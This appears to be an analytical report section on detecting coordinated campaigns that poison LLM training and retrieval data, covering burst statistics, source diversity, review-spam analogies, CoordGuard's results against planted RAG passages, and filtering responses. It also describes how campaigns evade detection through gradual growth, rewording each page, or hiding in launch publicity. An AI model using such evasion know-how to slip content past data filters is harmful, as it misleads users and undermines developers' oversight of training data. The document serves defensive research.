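Counting entities in a sample would take less compute than counting them in the full corpus. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated entity frequencies in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, from a random tenth of the documents. In a sample that size, a rise from 40 documents to 900 would appear as a rise from about 4 to 90, which is still obvious. A rise from 40 to 120 would appear as about 4 to 12, which chance alone would produce for about one entity in a thousand.

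Searching for names directly is simpler than entity linking. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) found that name-recognition software was either too imprecise or too slow for the 11-terabyte Dolma dataset, so the researchers searched for every known name of the roughly five million entities in Wikidata5M. A compressed index reduced the search time for 100 entities from 20 hours to 20 minutes.

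String search cannot distinguish a printer called Falcon from the bird. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a search based on entity links, which found at least 20 more correct passages than string search for 40% of moderately common entities. Both methods depend on a list of entities, and a newly launched printer may not be on it, so the developer would have to add product names as they start to recur.

The developer should count pages about the entity before removing near-duplicates, because deduplication erases much of the volume to be detected. Counting sites as well as pages also helps, as does adjusting for the size of each snapshot. *The Classification Power of Web Features* (Erdélyi, Benczúr and colleagues, 2014), which studied spam detection across successive crawls, warns that apparent changes in a site's pages may only reflect the order in which the crawler visited them, whereas whole sites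 are more stable.

### How large a rise is unusual

Suppose an average of 40 documents per snapshot mention the printer. If documents appeared independently and at a constant rate, the count would follow a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. A count of 66 or more would then occur about once in 10,000 snapshots.

Real writing comes in bursts, because a recall or a sale prompts many people to write at once. A geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is about as large as its mean, is a simple way to allow for this. With a mean of 40,

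chance of at least *n* documents = (40/41)^n

Under this formula, about one snapshot in five has a count of 66 or more, so a detector based on the Poisson distribution would often raise false alarms. A count of about 373 or more now occurs once in 10,000 snapshots. A count of 900 is still far above that, with a probability of about two in ten billion. But once the detector allows for bursts, a campaign that added 300 documents would no longer stand out.

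A developer has to estimate the true distribution from data. Even the 104 snapshots behind Olmo 3 are too few to show a one-in-10,000 event for a single product, so the developer would have to combine the histories of many products with similar averages. The baseline also needs regular updating. In the query-monitoring study, thresholds set once on early weeks failed to keep false alarms at the intended rate. Recalculating them from the previous four weeks fixed this for groups of 100 accounts but not for groups of 500.

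Even a perfectly calibrated detector would raise many false alarms. With 5 million entities and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000,

5,000,000 × 0.0001 = 500 false alarms per snapshot

With monthly snapshots, 500 false alarms per snapshot add up to 6,000 a year. If ten real campaigns were under way during one snapshot and the detector caught eight, only 8 of its 508 alarms, or 1.6%, would be real.

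Many of these alarms would concern obscure entities. He and colleagues found that about two thirds of the entities they counted appeared fewer than 1,000 times in all of Dolma, while about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. For an entity that averages one document every two snapshots, the geometric formula gives a threshold of nine documents, which a single new catalogue site could supply. Ignoring rises of fewer than 100 documents would eliminate most alarms about obscure entities, but it would also miss small campaigns about obscure products.

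### Telling a campaign from a product launch

Suppose the number of documents about the printer rises from 40 per snapshot to 900. The 860 extra documents might come from 12 sites that the company controls, or from 500 sites after the company launches a new version. The count is the same in both cases, so the developer has to look at who published the text.

The number of sites can mislead if a few of them supply most of the documents. A better measure is the effective number of sites:

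effective number = 1 / Σ p²

Here *p* is each site's share of the extra documents. Twelve sites with equal output have an effective number of 12. If 40 sites publish ten documents each about the launch and 460 publish one each, the effective number is 166.

Suppose also that the campaign publishes about 50 versions of each text, as in the earlier example, that 200 sites reprint the company's press release about the launch, and that the other 660 documents are all different.

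| Measure | Campaign | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Extra documents | 860 | 860 |
| Sites | 12 | 500 |
| Effective number of sites | 12 | 166 |
| Distinct wordings | about 17 | 661 |

Thorough deduplication alone would shrink this campaign to about 17 texts. The detector helps more against a campaign that writes every page from scratch, which would have 860 differently worded pages but still only 12 sites.

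Sites with different names may have one owner. A shared IP address is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove common control. Erdélyi and colleagues listed the IP addresses that served the most hosts in a 2010 crawl of .eu sites. One address served 3,544 hosts belonging to a single spam farm, and another served 3,198. But a third address served 1,374 hosts of blogactiv.eu, which they did not mark as a spam farm.

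Counting the sites that mention an entity is a poor way to detect comments planted on other people's pages. A campaign that left 860 comments across 500 unrelated sites would have the same site count as a launch covered by 500 sites. To catch the campaign, the developer would have to separate comments from the main text and compare their wording, author names and dates.

The developer can also check whether the documents all take the same side. Reviews of a new printer usually include some complaints, while pages from a coordinated campaign may include none. But agreement on matters of fact is weak evidence of coordination, since honest reports of an earthquake will all agree that it happened.

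*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) hypothesises that a model comparing two entities may favour the one mentioned more often in its training data, regardless of which answer is correct. If so, a campaign could also affect a model's answers with a large volume of neutral text, which a detector that looked only for praise would miss.

### What fake reviews and link spam suggest

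Review sites have dealt with a similar problem for longer. In *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection*, Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) studied 210,761 Amazon reviews of software. They divided each product's history into two-week periods, fitted a smooth curve to the number of reviews and looked for peaks above the product's own average. They found 10,251 bursts, far too many to treat each as an attack. They note that a successful television advertisement can also cause a burst.

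To separate the two causes, the method measured how many of each reviewer's reviews came with a verified purchase, how far their ratings differed from other people's, how similar their reviews were to one another, and how concentrated the reviews were in time. It then linked reviewers who appeared in the same burst, on the assumption that spammers tend to appear together. Of 4,465 reviewers, it labelled 508 as spammers and 794 as genuine, and put the rest in a mixed category.

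Three employees of a shopping site checked 50 reviewers the method had labelled spammers and 50 it had labelled genuine. On average they agreed with 38 of the spammer labels, and they judged only one of the reviewers labelled genuine to be a spammer. When the method used only purchase records and shared bursts, they agreed with just 28 of the 50 spammer labels. The other behavioural evidence therefore helped a lot, but about a quarter of the reviewers the method flagged were still probably innocent. Fei and colleagues could not measure how many spammers it missed.

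In one burst, almost all of a product's good reviews arrived within two weeks, while its one-star reviews came later, at scattered times. The method labelled six of the seven reviewers in that burst as spammers. A developer could look for the same pattern in web pages, although they have no equivalent of a verified purchase.

A campaign may also be detectable because the same sources promote other entities. *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2016) found that when a product on the review site Dianping had a burst of reviews, many spammers were likely to be reviewing both that product and many others. If the 12 sites praising the printer had also produced sudden rises for a mattress and a bank, this would suggest that a marketing firm was responsible. A web crawl is well suited to this check because it covers many sites. *Interpretable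 and effective opinion spam detection via temporal patterns mining across websites* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues) argues that methods limited to one review site's data can miss attacks.

Research on link spam is less encouraging. Spammers can create thousands of links to a page at once, so researchers have compared successive crawls to measure how quickly links grow:

growth rate = links absent from the earlier crawl / links in the earlier crawl

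Measuring change over time is a sound idea, but Erdélyi and colleagues found that it added very little to ordinary link features when classifying UK sites. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen spam site scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using only page content reached 0.893, and adding link features raised this to just 0.902.

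Their spam sites often contained copied text or lists of search terms, which content features catch easily. Fluent product praise would be harder for those features to catch, so changes in volume might be more useful for detecting it. *A Study of Link Farm Distribution and Evolution* found that many large link farms on the Japanese web had appeared within a single year and that few grew afterwards. This fits a sudden rise, but without a comparison with honest sites, it does not show how well sudden growth identifies spam.

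### Detecting agreement between differently worded texts

CoordGuard, a newer tool, looks for documents that make the same claim in different words. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu 2027, a conference paper released in October 2026) describes how it protects chatbots that look up passages before answering. In the paper's main test, an attacker plants three passages that support one false answer, and the chatbot reads the five passages that best match the question.

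CoordGuard converts the question and the passages into embeddings and scores each pair of passages *i* and *j*:

pair score = similarity(*i*, *j*) × min(relevance of *i*, relevance of *j*)

Relevance here means a passage's similarity to the question. CoordGuard links two passages when the pair's score is unusually high and treats the resulting groups as possible campaigns. It can remove the strongest group every time, or only when the group's score exceeds a threshold set using clean questions.

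| Setting | Attacks that succeed | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Always remove the strongest group | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Remove only above a threshold | 33.1% | 31.5% |

The attack figures cover questions for which at least one planted passage reached the chatbot. Always removing the strongest group stops most attacks but also interferes with about 90% of clean questions. In 80% of the clean cases where this reduced accuracy, CoordGuard had removed every passage that supported the right answer. Honest passages about one subject also resemble one another, which is why CoordGuard's AUC is only 0.657 to 0.740 across seven embedding models. Li, Guo and Xu write that geometry can be used to check whether passages are coordinated, but not whether they are true.

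Such a tool could serve as a second check on the detector's alarms. At one threshold, CoordGuard acted on 51% of attacked questions and 10% of clean ones. If the same rates applied to the 508 alarms, about 4 campaigns and 50 false alarms would remain. About 7% of the remaining alarms would be real, up from 1.6%, but the check would have discarded half of the campaigns. The rates might also be quite different for hundreds of web pages than for five retrieved passages.

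Some filters already search training data for patterns shared by many examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for captioned images that suppressed a range of attacks in 19 test configurations without being given the fraction of poisoned data, but false positives on clean datasets remained a problem. False positives would seriously limit a detector of coordinated campaigns, since most entities in most snapshots will have no campaign behind them.

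### What to do with flagged text

The detector's errors matter less if the response to an alarm does little harm to honest text. Suppose 20 of the printer's usual 40 documents favour a rival, each from a different site, and the other 20 take no side. The next table shows how often a model would train on the extra documents under each response, if it otherwise trained on each document once. The last column shows what happens to the launch if the developer mistakes it for a campaign.

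| Response | Campaign exposures | Dose share | Launch exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 97.7% | 860 |
| Remove all the extra documents | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Give each one a tenth of its normal weight | 86 | 81% | 86 |
| Keep at most three per site | 36 | 64% | 580 |
| Keep one per wording | 17 | 46% | 661 |

Removing the text works best against the campaign but does the most damage if the alarm is false. A rival could also exploit this response by publishing crude praise of the printer in the hope that the developer would delete everything written about it. Lowering the text's weight instead reduces the damage, but it treats a real campaign and a false alarm the same way.

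A cap per site removes 96% of the campaign's exposures but only 33% of the launch's. If the developer discovers that the 12 sites share an owner and applies the cap per owner, 3 campaign documents remain and the dose share falls to 13%. The cap is most harmful to a specialist site that has published dozens of careful tests of the same printer. Keeping one document per wording removes even less honest writing, but it doesn't reduce the dose from a campaign whose pages are each written from scratch.

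Human review can avoid many of these errors, but at 15 minutes per alarm, 500 false alarms would take 125 hours per snapshot. The people checking alarms would also need more than the text. Fei and colleagues note that it is very hard to tell whether a review is fake just by reading it, so their judges also saw each reviewer's profile and history. For web pages, the equivalent would be the site's owner, age and other publications. A sensible arrangement would apply a cap automatically and keep human review for decisions to remove text.

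The clearest example of removal in a real pipeline filters text by source and topic rather than by volume. *TildeOpen LLM* cites outside investigations of how Russian state-controlled media spread falsehoods on the web and into chatbots. The developers blocked listed propaganda sites, many of which European authorities had already banned, but still found pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text. They then divided the Russian text into 200 clusters with a topic model, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, and removed clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

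This step removed about 5% of the Russian documents, or about 4 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. The filter does not depend on a sudden rise in volume, so it can remove propaganda that has been online for years. But it also removes independent Russian reporting on the war that contradicts the propaganda, so the model's dose of propaganda falls while the dose share on these subjects may hardly change.

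Graf and colleagues propose more selective measures against planted comments, none of which they tested. Extraction software could strip comments or filter them separately from the main text. Developers could flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also treat a page as riskier if it has gained comments since the last crawl. On its own, this last check would flag every active forum. Counting how often each product appears in the new comments would flag fewer of them, and would also cover campaigns spread over many sites.

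### Slow campaigns, new products and legitimate coordination

A campaign can avoid a sudden rise by adding text gradually. If the count grows by 10% per snapshot, it takes about 33 snapshots to go from 40 to 900, and a baseline calculated from recent snapshots rises with it. Comparing each count with much older ones would help, as would checking which sites supply the text even without a sudden change. But for many legitimate products, most of the text comes from the manufacturer and a few shops, so checking the sources this way would raise many more false alarms. Neither check is much use against text that was already plentiful when the records began, such as official wording on some Chinese political subjects.

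New products have no baseline. Erdélyi and colleagues had the same problem with sites that appeared only in their last snapshot, and had to fill in default values. For a new printer, the developer could use the launches of similar printers as a baseline and compare the number of sites as well as the number of documents. A campaign could still hide some of its text among the publicity around a launch, when a company has good reason to publish a lot.

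News produces the sharpest genuine rises in text about one entity. When a printer catches fire and its maker recalls it, hundreds of sites may report the recall within days, many using the same agency article. The repeated wording would make the coverage look more like a campaign, even though the number of sites would suggest otherwise. Capping the number of copies works better here than removing them all, because keeping a few preserves the facts.

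The hardest objection to this kind of detection is that coordination is often legitimate. Health ministries arrange for many sites to publish the same vaccine advice, and charities and political parties ask their supporters to repeat a message. A detector that only counts documents cannot distinguish these from a covert advertising campaign. Someone at the company training the model would have to decide which coordinated text it may learn from, and could favour the company's commercial partners or political views.

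A cap that applies equally to every publisher avoids most of these judgements, and a developer could publish the rule so that outsiders could check it. But in a language with few publishers, 12 sites may make up the entire independent press, and a cap designed for English would discard much of their reporting. The developer would have to set a separate cap for each language, based on how many independent sites normally publish in it.
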